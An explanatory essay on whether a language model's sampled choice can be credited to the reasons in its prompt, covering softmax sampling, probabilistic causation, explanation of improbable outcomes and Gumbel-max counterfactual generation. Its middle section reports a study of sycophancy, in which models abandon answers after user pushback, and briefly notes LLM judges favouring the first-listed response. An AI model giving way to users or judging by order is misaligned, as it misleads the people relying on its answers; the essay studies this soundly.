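# When a model's choice is sampled: probability shifts and the reasons that moved it

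## How a model's choice is drawn, and what it means to be moved by a reason

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in small pieces. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and software then usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model makes decisions the same way, so identical requests can lead to different decisions. Philosophers explain why a person made a choice by citing the reasons for which the person acted, but it is not obvious how to explain a model's choice this way when that choice depends partly on chance.

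Suppose a firm asks a model to choose between two suppliers, A and B. The prompt (the text the firm sends to the model) describes both suppliers and includes the sentence "B often delivers late". The model picks A. The sentence states a consideration, meaning a fact or claim that could count for or against an option. Did that consideration move the model to pick A? The model might have picked A without it, and might have picked B with it, since a late supplier can still be the better one. Any effect the sentence had was on the odds that the model would pick A.

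### How the draw works

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, lay out what happens at a single step. The model processes all the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, its logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so the softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

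p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that the software divides every logit by before sampling. A low T concentrates probability on the top-scoring token. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-service system has four possible next steps, with logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1, softmax gives a probability of 0.637 to looking up the order, 0.202 to escalating the case, 0.142 to asking for clarification and 0.019 to denying the request. The output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible outputs for a particular prompt and sampling setting.

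The software generates a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. It assigns each option a stretch of that interval as long as the option's probability, then selects the option whose stretch contains the number. In the customer-service example, 0.5 leads to looking up the order and 0.7 leads to an escalation. The output stays the same if the prompt, the model, the settings, the numerical details of the computation and the state of the number generator all stay the same. The random numbers are the sampling noise, and together with the output distribution they determine the output.

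With two options the formula gets simpler. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_A/T) gives

p(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B)/T))

The probability of choosing A is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, applied to A's logit lead over B divided by the temperature T. Adding the same amount to both logits doesn't change the lead, so it doesn't change the probability. A lead of zero gives A a probability of one half at any temperature.

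How much the sentence about B matters can depend on how likely each option is without it. In the close case, B is slightly more likely without the sentence, and adding it makes A the more likely choice. In the settled case, A is already more likely, and the sentence raises its probability further.

| At T = 1 | Close case | Settled case |
|---|---|---|
| A's logit lead without the sentence | −0.5 | 1 |
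| A's logit lead with the sentence | 1.5 | 3 |
| p(A) without the sentence | 0.378 | 0.731 |
| p(A) with the sentence | 0.818 | 0.953 |

The sentence adds 2 to the lead in both cases, which multiplies the odds of A against B by about 7.4. But the probability of A rises by 0.440 in the close case and only 0.222 in the settled case, because the logistic curve flattens towards its ends.

Most written answers are more than one token long. The software appends each token it draws to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the next token from the longer text, and the software draws again. An early draw can therefore affect everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in a system that acts on the model's output, one different token can determine whether the system looks up an order or escalates a complaint.

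This matters for the choice between suppliers because many models write out some reasoning before they answer. Suppose the model first writes a line about either delivery or price, then picks A 90% of the time after a line about delivery and 20% of the time after a line about price. If the sentence about B raises the chance of a line about delivery from roughly 0.25 to 0.88, the overall probability of A rises from 0.378 to 0.818, just as in the close case. All of the sentence's effect on the final token would then come through the line of reasoning.

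For longer answers like this, p(A) is the total probability of all the texts that end in A. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, notes that temperature rescales the logits at every position, so dividing an answer's overall log-probability by T and applying softmax gives the wrong result. The two-option formula is exact when the choice is a single token, and the close and settled cases assume that it is.

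### Reasons that justify, motivate and explain

Philosophers use the word "reason" for several things. A normative reason, sometimes called a justifying reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration the agent acted on. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains why the action happened, even if it neither favoured the action nor guided the agent.

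The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes justifying, motivating and explanatory reasons using the case of Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has led him to believe that she is unfaithful. Othello had no justifying reason, since she was faithful and infidelity would hardly have justified killing her anyway. Her supposed infidelity was his motivating reason, and the fact that he believed in it explains the killing. These two are distinct, though easy to confuse, because Othello was deliberating about what he thought Desdemona had done, not about his own state of mind.

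What justifies, motivates and explains the supplier choice can differ in the same way. If B is in fact punctual, its lateness cannot justify picking A, though its supposed lateness may still have motivated the choice, and the presence of the sentence in the prompt may explain it. Some explanations have nothing to do with the merits of the options. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to judge which of two written responses was better, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the response it saw first on 21 of 29 questions. If the firm's prompt described A first, that might explain why the model picked A, but it would not be a reason to prefer A.

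Whether the sentence moved the model is a question about motivating reasons. An agent can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them, a possibility central to Donald Davidson's argument that motivating reasons are causes. In the encyclopedia's example, someone vacuums early in the morning. They will have no time later, and the noise will also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but perhaps they act for only one of these reasons. Similarly, if the prompt also mentions that A is cheaper, the model might have picked A on price alone. Showing that the sentence was in the prompt and supported A would therefore not be enough to show that it moved the model.

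On most accounts, an agent has to know or at least believe a consideration to act on it. Someone who doubts that language models believe anything can take "the model's reason" to mean the consideration that produced the choice, but the difficulty about chance still arises.

### Taking the consideration away

An obvious test is to remove the consideration and see whether the choice changes. This fits how people ordinarily explain actions. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* observes that explanations citing an agent's beliefs and desires support claims about what would have happened otherwise: had Othello not believed Desdemona unfaithful, he would not have killed her. Unlike Othello's choice, a model's can be rerun, with "B often delivers late" deleted and the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model now picks B, the sentence seems to have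 moved it, and if it still picks A, the sentence seems to have had no effect.

This test would work tolerably well for a program that always gave the same answer to the same prompt, except where some other consideration would have been enough for A by itself. Under sampling, one rerun is weak evidence because the choice can change even when the prompt doesn't. In the close case, resending the full prompt yields B 18% of the time. A sentence with no influence can therefore pass the test. Suppose p(A) is exactly 0.6 with or without a remark about the colour of B's lorries. After a run that ended in A, deleting the remark and rerunning once will still yield B 40% of the time.

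A single rerun can just as easily hide a real effect. In the close case, the sentence more than doubles the probability of A, but a rerun without it still yields A 38% of the time. In the settled case, the sentence cuts the chance of B from 27% to under 5%, but a rerun without it still yields A 73% of the time, so most people who ran the test once would conclude that the sentence did nothing.

Real models vary this much on some questions. Yagubyan had each model judge each of the 29 comparisons 50 times at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority verdict for their question, and for 28% of questions the figure was above 20%. Other questions got the same verdict in every run. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. Some of the variation came from response order rather than sampling, because Yagubyan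 shuffled the two responses between runs and these models were sensitive to their order. The models are also small and now old, and the paired responses were close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner example. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a job candidate, and ran each prompt 100 times without changing it. On eight of the prompts the answers varied widely, with an average of 46.3% in favour of an interview. The researchers picked both the model and the prompts for their variability, so the results don't show how common such decisions are. They do show that an unchanged prompt can produce a nearly even split on a decision that would matter to the candidate.

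Turning sampling off, so that the model always takes the top-scoring token, would not solve the problem, because the firm wants to know about a choice the model made with sampling on, and a run with sampling off is a different experiment. Users of some current models also do not have that option. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 returns an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but the default. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Even without sampling, some variation can remain, because providers process many users' requests in batches, and the make-up of a batch can shift the logits slightly, which can change the top-scoring token when two are nearly tied.

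The sensible fix is to run the prompt many times with the sentence and many times without it, then compare how often the model chooses A. With 100 runs of each, the expected difference is 0.44 in the close case (standard error about 0.06) and 0.22 in the settled case (standard error about 0.05), so either effect would usually be easy to detect.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, made this kind of comparison on eleven frontier models, with about 760,000 runs. Sycophancy is the tendency of models to give way to users. Huang and Zhang took conversations in which a model had already answered a question, added one line of pushback from the user, and asked for the answer again. The control was the same conversation with only that line deleted. They defined a line's effect as the rate at which the answer changed with the line minus the rate without it. The subtraction matters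 because on some arithmetic problems Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in as many as 26% of control runs.

They also found that a user who stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on moral questions where a model's own repeated answers had been divided than on questions where its answers had all agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 91.7 points on the ten most divided questions and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. This is only loosely parallel to the contrast between the close and settled cases, because the user pushed against the model's leaning, whereas in the settled case the sentence pushes the same way as the leaning. But the same push does seem to have a much larger effect when the model is close to evenly divided.

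Comparing rates shows how a consideration changed the output distribution. Macar and colleagues argue that claims about what caused a model's answer need evidence of this sort, and that a single sampled chain of reasoning is inadequate for them. The firm, though, received one answer. In the close case 38% of runs would have ended in A without the sentence, and the rates alone do not reveal whether this run was one of them. Here there is room for real disagreement about what it takes for the sentence to have moved the model, and there are five main views:

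- The sentence moved the model if it made the choice of A more likely than it would otherwise have been, as it did in both the close and the settled case.
- The sentence moved the model only if the same random numbers, applied to the prompt without it, would have produced B.
- The sentence moved the model only if it worked through the reasoning that actually led to A in this run.
- Considerations explain the model's tendency to pick A, and there is no further reason why this particular draw came out as A.
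- Influence is not enough, because the order of the options can have influence too, so the model must have treated B's lateness as counting against B.

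## The view that a reason moved the choice if it made the choice more likely

Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never develop it. In the second half of the twentieth century, cases like this led many philosophers to drop the idea that an effect must always follow its cause and to propose that causes make their effects more likely. If motivating reasons are causes, as Davidson argued, the proposal also applies to reasons. On this view, "B often delivers late" moved the model to pick A if the sentence made that choice more likely.

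### Why a correlation is not enough

In the simplest version of this view, C causes E if P(E | C) > P(E | not C), where P(E | C) is the probability of E given C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives a barometer as a counterexample. When atmospheric pressure falls, the mercury in the barometer drops and a storm often follows. A storm is more likely given a drop in the mercury, but the drop doesn't cause the storm, because falling pressure causes both. The inequality also doesn't distinguish a cause from its effect, because if C makes E more likely, then E makes C more likely.

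Hans Reichenbach, whose book on the subject appeared in 1956, after his death, and Patrick Suppes, writing in 1970, arrived independently at equivalent definitions that deal with both problems. On their account, C causes E if:

- C happens before E;
- E is more likely given C than given the absence of C; and
- nothing that happens before C, or at the same time, screens C off from E.

An event A screens C off from E if, given A, C makes no difference to the probability of E. For example, a drop in air pressure screens a barometer's reading off from a storm, because someone who already knows the pressure has dropped learns nothing more from the barometer about whether a storm is coming.

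The firm could have the same problem with its own records. Suppose it has kept thousands of old prompts comparing A and B, and the model picked A more often when the prompt mentioned that B was late. Perhaps buyers who dislike B tend to mention its lateness and also describe everything else about it unfavourably. The buyer's dislike would then be a common cause, and the correlation would not show that the sentence about lateness affected the model's choice.

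Correlations between causes can also hide a real effect. Nancy Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, gives the example of smokers who exercise. If smokers exercise much more than non-smokers, and exercise protects the heart more than smoking harms it, smokers may have no more heart disease, or even less. But smoking still makes heart disease more likely both among people who exercise and among people who don't. This reversal is an instance of Simpson's paradox.

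Suppose, similarly, that buyers mainly bother to mention B's lateness when B is so cheap that it would otherwise be the obvious choice:

| | p(A) without the sentence | p(A) with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| B is much cheaper | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Prices are similar | 0.70 | 0.85 |

If B is much cheaper in 90% of the prompts that contain the sentence and in 10% of those that don't, the model picks A in 44.5% of the prompts with the sentence and 65% of those without it. Anyone reading the records would conclude that the sentence makes the model less likely to pick A, although it raises the probability of A at either price.

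On Cartwright's corrected account, C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation where all the other causes of E are held fixed. She makes an exception for factors that C itself brings about, because holding those fixed would hide C's effect. In the earlier example of a model that reasons before it answers, a researcher who compared only the runs containing a line about delivery would find that the sentence had no effect, because it affected the answer only through that line.

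Cartwright's condition refers to causes on both sides, so it doesn't reduce causation to probability, and she doesn't present it as an analysis of causation. Applying it to heart disease also requires a great deal of causal knowledge about what else affects the heart.

### What editing the prompt achieves

Medical researchers assign patients to treatment at random so that other causes are about equally common in both groups. This spares them from listing every other cause. An experimenter can do better with a language model, because the firm can run one prompt both ways, while no patient can both take a drug and not take it. Any effect the buyer's opinion of B had on the rest of the wording is the same in both versions, because that wording is identical. The prices are also identical, as is anything else in the prompt that Cartwright would want to hold fixed.

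The comparison still needs a baseline. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (Park and Zhou, 2025) sets out a general mathematical theory of causal effects and applies it to language models. In this theory, each prompt gives a probability to every event in the output. An event can be a property of the whole text, such as being about politics or, in the supplier example, ending in a choice of A. A prompt affects an event if the event's probability under that prompt differs from its average probability over all the prompts that people send.

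Their example shows how much the baseline matters. If the baseline is all prompts, a request for politically progressive text barely changes the probability of conservative political text, which was already very rare. If the baseline is prompts that ask for political text, the same request makes conservative text much less likely.

For the supplier choice, the natural baseline is the same prompt with the sentence deleted. Replacing the sentence with "B always delivers on time" would measure the effect of reading one claim rather than the other, and the shift would probably be larger. The claim that the sentence made A more likely is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the prompt would have contained instead.

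*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of language model training, notes that changing the input tests whether a model is sensitive to some information, but not where or how the model uses it. On the probability-raising view, a reason moved the choice if its presence in the prompt made the choice more likely, regardless of how the model used it.

### Lewis's account of chancy causes

David Lewis (1986), in *Postscripts to "Causation"*, developed a version of the view for particular events, which is what the firm needs. Suppose c and e both happened, and just after c the chance of e was x. If the chance of e would have been much less than x without c, then e depended causally on c, and c was a cause of e. Lewis compares the actual chance of e with the chance it would have had without c, whereas earlier theories compared conditional probabilities. One advantage is that his comparison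 still makes sense when c was bound to happen. If the firm's template always includes the sentence about B, P(A | no sentence) is undefined because the sentence is never absent, but there is still an answer to what the model would have done without it.

A cause need not make its effect likely. Lewis imagines someone connecting a bomb to a randomiser, perhaps one driven by radioactive decay, and setting it to a low probability. If the bomb goes off, that person caused the explosion, because an explosion would have been much less likely still if nobody had set up the bomb.

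Here is how the account applies to the close case:

1. Both events happened: the prompt contained "B often delivers late", and the model picked A.
2. Just after the model received the prompt, and before the draw, the chance of A was 0.818.
3. If the prompt had lacked the sentence but had otherwise been the same, the chance of A would have been 0.378.
4. The actual chance is about 2.2 times the counterfactual one, so the sentence raised the chance of A.

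It is unclear whether 0.378 is "much less" than 0.818. Lewis means less by a large factor, and his examples involve factors of ten or more. In the settled case the factor is only 1.3. Someone who thinks any increase is enough will say the sentence moved the model in both cases, but under Lewis's wording neither case can be decided until someone says how large the factor has to be.

One attraction of this view is that it allows a consideration to have moved a choice that might have happened anyway. In the close case, the model had a 38% chance of picking A without the sentence, but the sentence can still have moved the choice, just as smoking can cause lung cancer in someone who might have developed it anyway. The view also fits how people talk about their own reasons. Someone who took a job because of the salary can admit that they might have taken it for less.

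The view's other attraction is that it lets influence come in degrees. In an essay on causal explanation, Lewis describes a car crash whose causes included an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver. Several considerations can likewise contribute to one choice. Suppose the prompt in the close case also mentions that A is cheaper, that this adds 1 to A's logit lead, and that the effects of price and lateness on the lead add up. Deleting the remark about price would lower the probability of A from 0.818 to 0.622, and deleting the sentence about lateness would lower it to 0.378, so both considerations moved the model, and lateness moved it more.

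This view also offers an answer to Davidson's question about people who have two reasons and act on only one. If deleting the remark about price leaves the probability of A unchanged, then on this view price did not move the choice, however good a reason it was. But the probability might stay the same even if price did move the choice, because something else would have taken its place. Lewis handles such backups by letting causation run along a chain of events, each of which raises the chance of the next, so the first event need not raise the chance of the last.

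### When the model picks the less likely option

In the close case, the model sometimes picks B even with the sentence in the prompt. The sentence lowered the chance of B from 0.622 to 0.182, so it did not move the model to pick B, and the model picked B despite B's lateness.

In a parallel example from Cartwright, she sprays the poison oak in her garden with a defoliant that kills 90% of the plants it touches. The spraying explains why some plants died, but it doesn't explain why others survived, because spraying made survival less likely. Similarly, B's lateness can be the reason for a choice of A but not for a choice of B.

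Something else may still have moved the model to pick B. Suppose the prompt also mentions that B offers a longer guarantee, and that without this A's lead would have been 2.5, not 1.5. The guarantee then more than doubled the chance of B, from 0.076 to 0.182. B remained unlikely, but less so, just as the person with the bomb made an unlikely explosion less unlikely. So on this view, improbable choices can have reasons as well as probable ones. If nothing in the prompt favoured B, then on this view there was no reason for the choice, although it may have another kind of explanation, such as the order in which the prompt described the suppliers.

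Suppose the firm asks why the model picked B when A was more than four times as likely. Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of scientific explanation, would have said that the choice had no explanation. He held that a statistical explanation must show that the event was highly probable, so that someone who knew the facts beforehand could have expected it. Mellor (1976) likewise argued in *Probable Explanation* that an explanation must make probable what it explains.

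Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, replies with a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black stop. On Hempel's account, physics can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, though the same random process produces both results. Each red stop is also as improbable as the black one, so Hempel's account would allow an explanation of why the wheel stopped on red but not of why it stopped at that particular red stop.

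Richard Jeffrey had already argued that the explanation is the same whatever the outcome, because explaining an outcome means understanding the random process that produced it. He made an exception for outcomes so probable that people can treat them as certain, but Railton objects that this exception is inconsistent with Jeffrey's own argument. Wesley Salmon also rejected the demand for high probability, and thought that even a factor that lowers an event's probability can help explain it.

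Railton's example is a uranium nucleus that decays during a short interval, although the average nucleus of its kind lasts billions of years. He explains this by deriving a law for the chance of decay from quantum theory, applying it to this nucleus, and adding in parentheses that the nucleus did decay. He argues that asking for something further that made the nucleus decay, when it might not have, is asking for a chance process that involves no chance.

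An explanation of the choice of B could take the same form. The prompt and the model gave A a lead of 1.5, softmax turned this into a 0.182 chance of B, and the draw produced B. The sentence about lateness is part of this explanation because it helped set the chance at 0.182, but it counted against B. In the terms of the earlier distinction, it is an explanatory reason for the choice of B but not a motivating one. Salmon and Railton can therefore be right about explanation without committing us to saying that the model picked B because B was late.

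Other philosophers hold that improbable outcomes can be explained, but less well than probable ones. Strevens (2000), in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?*, argues that the explanations physicists give in statistical physics conflict with the idea that the size of a probability makes no difference to how well it explains an outcome. Clatterbuck (2020), in *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, replies that biology is a better test, and that biologists favoured theories for giving outcomes the correct probabilities, whether or not those were high.

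In *Inference to the Best Explanation and the New Size Elitism*, Katrina Elliott attacks one of the main motivations for preferring high probabilities. That motivation relies on the idea that scientists should believe whichever theory would best explain the evidence if it were true. Elliott argues that the features that make a theory credible, such as plausibility and simplicity, don't track how well it would explain the evidence. A creationist theory on which light has been slowing down since a recent creation is much less plausible than the standard theory, but if true, it would explain just as well why distant stars are visible.

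Clatterbuck's standard seems more useful for a model's choices. An explanation that gives B an 18% chance is definite enough for the firm to check by running the prompt again, and it would be a worse explanation if it gave B a 60% chance. Strevens may still be right about physics, but that wouldn't count against the probability-raising view, because how probable a choice was is separate from how much a consideration contributed to it. For example, A was more probable in the settled case than in the close case, even though the sentence contributed less.

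Lewis thinks that a chance event can have causes, but that there can be no explanation of why it happened rather than not. The firm can learn which considerations favoured B and how strongly, but they don't explain why this run produced B when most runs produce A. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, goes further and holds that theories of chance explain only the probabilities of outcomes, not the individual outcomes, whether likely or unlikely. That would undermine the probability-raising view even when the model picks A.

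### A kind of choice and a particular choice

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about smoking in general, while "Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer" is about one person. The general claim can be true even though smoking played no part in some smokers' cancers. Reichenbach, Suppes and Cartwright were mainly concerned with general claims, and Cartwright points out that aspirin relieves headaches even though a particular aspirin sometimes doesn't.

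Claims about models can also be more or less general. "Mentioning lateness makes the model less likely to choose a supplier" covers many different prompts, and it may have exceptions. For example, a firm with no storage space might welcome a late delivery. On Cartwright's definition, one such background would make the claim false. John Dupré objected that this is too strict. He imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protect its carriers from lung cancer. He thought people would still say that smoking causes lung cancer, so the test should be whether smoking raises the risk across a representative sample. The firm doesn't need to settle this dispute, because it is asking about its own prompt, where the background is fixed.

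Running that prompt many times with and without the sentence supports a narrower claim, that adding the sentence to this prompt makes the model more likely to pick A. This is still a claim about a kind of choice. To apply it to the one answer the firm received, Lewis needs each individual event to have its own chance. He admits that he doesn't like such chances, though he thinks science needs them. They are easier to accept for a language model. When the choice is a single token, the computer calculates the 0.818 during the run that produces A, so the figure applies to that run as well as to the long series.

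But the two chances are the same in every run of the close case that ends in A, so the view gives the same verdict on all of these runs. Lewis considers an objection to this. Suppose an event had an 88% chance with c and would have had a 3% chance without it. The opponent says that c very probably caused the event, but that the event might have been one of the few that would have happened anyway, in which case c was not a cause. Lewis replies that this assumes a hidden fact about what would have happened without c. If the outcome would really have been a matter of chance, nothing settles whether the event would have occurred without c, and it is true only that it would have had a 3% chance.

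The reply depends on the chance being genuine. Lewis concedes that the objection is correct for "counterfeit chance", where tiny details that nobody can discover in advance settle the outcome. Railton's model also requires a truly indeterministic process. The pseudo-random numbers that normally decide a language model's draw are counterfeit chance, so by Lewis's standard there may well be a fact about whether the model would have picked A without the sentence. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), which describes a method of steering a model by altering its internal state, notes that a counterfactual in Judea Pearl's framework for causal models requires re-evaluating the system under the same randomness.

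A defender can reply that the generator is the wrong place to look for the model's reasons. Suppose two computers run the same model on the same prompt, one with a pseudo-random generator and the other with random numbers from radioactive decay. Both give A a 0.818 chance with the sentence and a 0.378 chance without it, and the sentence has the same effect on the logits. It would be odd if B's lateness definitely moved the model on one computer and only probably moved it on the other. This is a good argument for using the output distribution to measure how strongly the model responds to a consideration. It is less convincing about a single choice, because the first computer's choice involves a further fact that the defender has to say doesn't matter.

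Runs that end in A can also differ in ways unrelated to the generator. In the example where the model reasons before it answers, about 3% of the choices of A follow a line about price and no line about delivery. The sentence about lateness raised the chance of A as much at the start of those runs as at the start of the others, so on the probability-raising view it moved the model just as much. In *Probabilistic Causation and Causal Processes*, Menzies uses cases with backup causes to argue that one event usually causes another only if an unbroken process links them. In these runs, it is hard to see what process would link B's lateness to the choice.

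## The view that the random draw should be held fixed

The firm's model picked A using a particular pseudo-random number. The firm could delete "B often delivers late" from the prompt and use the same number to sample from the new probabilities. On this view, the sentence moved the model if and only if the choice would then have been B.

Suppose A's part of the interval starts at 0. In the close case, it ends at 0.818 with the sentence and at 0.378 without it. If the draw is 0.5, the model picks A with the sentence and B without it, so the sentence moved the model. If the draw is 0.3, the model picks A either way, so the sentence made no difference to that run. The probability-raising view doesn't distinguish between these two runs.

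Holding the number fixed also removes the false alarms that make a single ordinary rerun such weak evidence. Deleting an irrelevant remark, such as the one about the colour of B's lorries, doesn't move either stretch, so a one-token choice between two options always stays the same when the old number is reused.

The proposal treats the sampling noise as one more input. Researchers express this as a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its causes and a noise term. Once the noise is known, the equations are deterministic. To work out a counterfactual, researchers infer the noise from what happened, change the variable of interest, and recompute everything that depends on that variable, keeping the noise the same.

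### The Gumbel-max method

A single number and a list of stretches is one way to sample. Most of the research on counterfactuals for language models uses another, the Gumbel-max method, which gives every option its own noise:

1. For each option i, draw a random number u_i between 0 and 1 and compute g_i = −log(−log u_i). Values produced this way follow the Gumbel distribution, and 98% of them lie between about −1.5 and 4.6.
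2. Add g_i to the option's scaled logit, z_i/T.
3. Choose the option with the largest total.

This reproduces softmax sampling exactly. With w_i = exp(z_i/T), the total for option i is −log((−log u_i)/w_i), so the option with the largest total is the one with the smallest (−log u_i)/w_i. That value behaves like the time until an alarm clock rings, if the clock can ring at any moment and rings at an average rate of w_i. No matter when the first ring comes, the chance that it came from clock i is w_i divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

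With two options, only the difference between the two noise values matters. In the close case at T = 1, the model picks A with the sentence if 1.5 + g_A − g_B is above zero, and picks A without it if −0.5 + g_A − g_B is above zero. When g_A − g_B is greater than 0.5, the model picks A either way, and when it is less than −1.5, the model picks B either way. When it is between −1.5 and 0.5, the model picks A with the sentence and B without it.

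Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, proposed using this old method to estimate what would have happened to individual patients under different treatment. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and had a program learn a treatment policy from the records, with blood glucose and diabetes hidden from it. Two standard evaluation methods rated the learned policy above the one that had produced the records, though it was much worse. Holding the noise fixed gave an average estimate that was just as optimistic, but it also identified the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. For one of these patients, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low.

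Oberst and Sontag had to assume that illness progresses as if sampled by the Gumbel-max method. A language model's software can use that method to draw its tokens and store the noise.

### Replaying the noise in language models

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a sampler that holds the random draw fixed. It saves the state of the random number generator at every step, so it can recreate the noise for each position after someone edits the text. Reusing the seed alone would not be enough, because the edited text may contain a different number of tokens.

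In one demonstration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, had written a story about a Captain Lyra. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue. The wording soon departed from the original when the model used fresh noise, but with the stored noise it repeated the original for another sentence or so before the plot changed. Lyra's treasure fades away as she touches it, while Maeve is reunited with her lost love.

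They then took answers to 2,000 questions from two small models, twice replaced one token in each answer, and regenerated the rest. They measured similarity by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. For both models, and at every sampling setting they tried, texts that reused the noise stayed closer to the original than texts with fresh noise.

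They also had Llama generate census entries for fictional people and then switched each person's sex. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose, even though the generated men and women had the same median income before the switch. Fresh reruns with the sex switched would also reveal an average effect like this one. Reusing the stored noise also shows how each fictional person's income changes, which is closer to what the firm wants to know about its own run.

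If nobody stored the noise, we can still infer something about it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that the token in the text must have had the largest total. Its algorithm draws a plausible value for the winning total, draws the other totals so that they fall below it, and subtracts the logits to recover the noise. Each repetition gives another possible set of noise values, so the result is a distribution over counterfactual texts. In the close case, knowing that the model picked A shows only that g_A − g_B was above −1.5, but the firm needs to know whether it was above 0.5.

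Ravfogel and colleagues changed the models rather than the prompts. In one test, they edited GPT2-XL, an older model, to place the Louvre in Rome, and generated 500 continuations of Wikipedia openings. The continuations had little to do with the Louvre, so an ideal edit would have left them unchanged, but the counterfactual versions differed from the originals by around 10–15% in edit distance. In sentences about the Louvre, the edit changed more than the city. In one, the founding date moved from 1308 to 1108 and a pope became the founder.

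More recent work extends the method to other tasks. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares different models under the same noise, which can reduce the number of samples needed and change how the models rank. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) rewrites students' texts using noise recovered from the originals, and can adjust how closely each rewrite follows its original.

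Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, apply this view to a model that configures a simulated 5G network. They wanted to predict what the network would have done if the operator had worded a request differently. Over 100 test cases, replaying the model's noise and an estimate of the network's noise gave an average error of 0.15 for data throughput, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run. They defined the correct answer as the result of a rerun with the same random seed, so the experiment shows that the method can approximate such a rerun but can't show that the rerun is the right standard.

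### The probability of necessity

If the firm knows the random draw, it can tell whether the model would have picked A without the sentence. If it knows only that the prompt contained the sentence and that the model picked A, it can still ask how likely it is that the model would not have picked A otherwise. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without some factor, given that the factor was present and the outcome did occur.

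The answer depends on the coupling, the rule that says how the noise of the actual case carries over to the counterfactual case. But Tian and Pearl's bounds hold under any coupling. Write p₁ for the probability of A with the sentence and p₀ for its probability without it. Then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

where PN is the probability of necessity. This form of the bounds requires that nothing influences both the presence of the sentence and the choice, which the firm ensures by editing the prompt itself.

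The bounds follow from counting outcomes in 1,000 hypothetical runs of the close case. With the sentence, 818 runs end in A. Without it, 378 end in A and 622 end in B. Removing the sentence must therefore change at least 440 of the 818 runs, and can change at most 622. Dividing by 818 gives 0.54 and 0.76.

| Probability of necessity at T = 1 | Close case | Settled case |
|---|---|---|
| Shared noise, and the sentence never works against A | 0.54 | 0.23 |
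| Fresh, independent noise | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| The most that any coupling allows | 0.76 | 0.28 |

The first row assumes what Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, which here means that adding the sentence never changes a run's outcome from A to B. With two options, Gumbel-max satisfies this condition, and so does using a single random number to pick from a list in a fixed order. Fresh noise gives 0.62, the rate at which the model picks B without the sentence, because the counterfactual run is then independent of the actual one.

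A simple sampler that always lists the more probable option first produces the highest value. With the sentence, A comes first and is picked for random numbers up to 0.818. Without it, B comes first and is picked for numbers up to 0.622. Every number below 0.622 therefore gives A with the sentence and B without it, and these make up 76% of the numbers that give A with the sentence. For numbers above 0.818, the sentence has the opposite effect, changing the model's choice from A to B.

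The coupling matters much less in the settled case. The highest value there is only 0.28, so under any coupling, most choices of A would have been the same without the sentence.

These figures assume the probabilities are known. If the firm has to estimate them from 100 runs with the sentence and 100 without, the value of 0.54 has a standard error of about 0.06. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives conservative bounds for Gumbel-max counterfactuals when the probabilities are uncertain.

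### Why the probabilities don't fix the coupling

With more than two options, the sampler can also affect which option the model would have picked instead. Suppose a third supplier, C, is added, and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with some consideration in the prompt and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 without it. One sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives each option an interval as wide as its probability, in list order. If the order is A, B, C, numbers from 0.3 to 0.5 give A with the consideration and B without it, so whenever removing the consideration changes a choice of A, the new choice is B. If the order is A, C, B, the new choice is always C. Under Gumbel-max, it is B 25% of the time and C 75% of the time.

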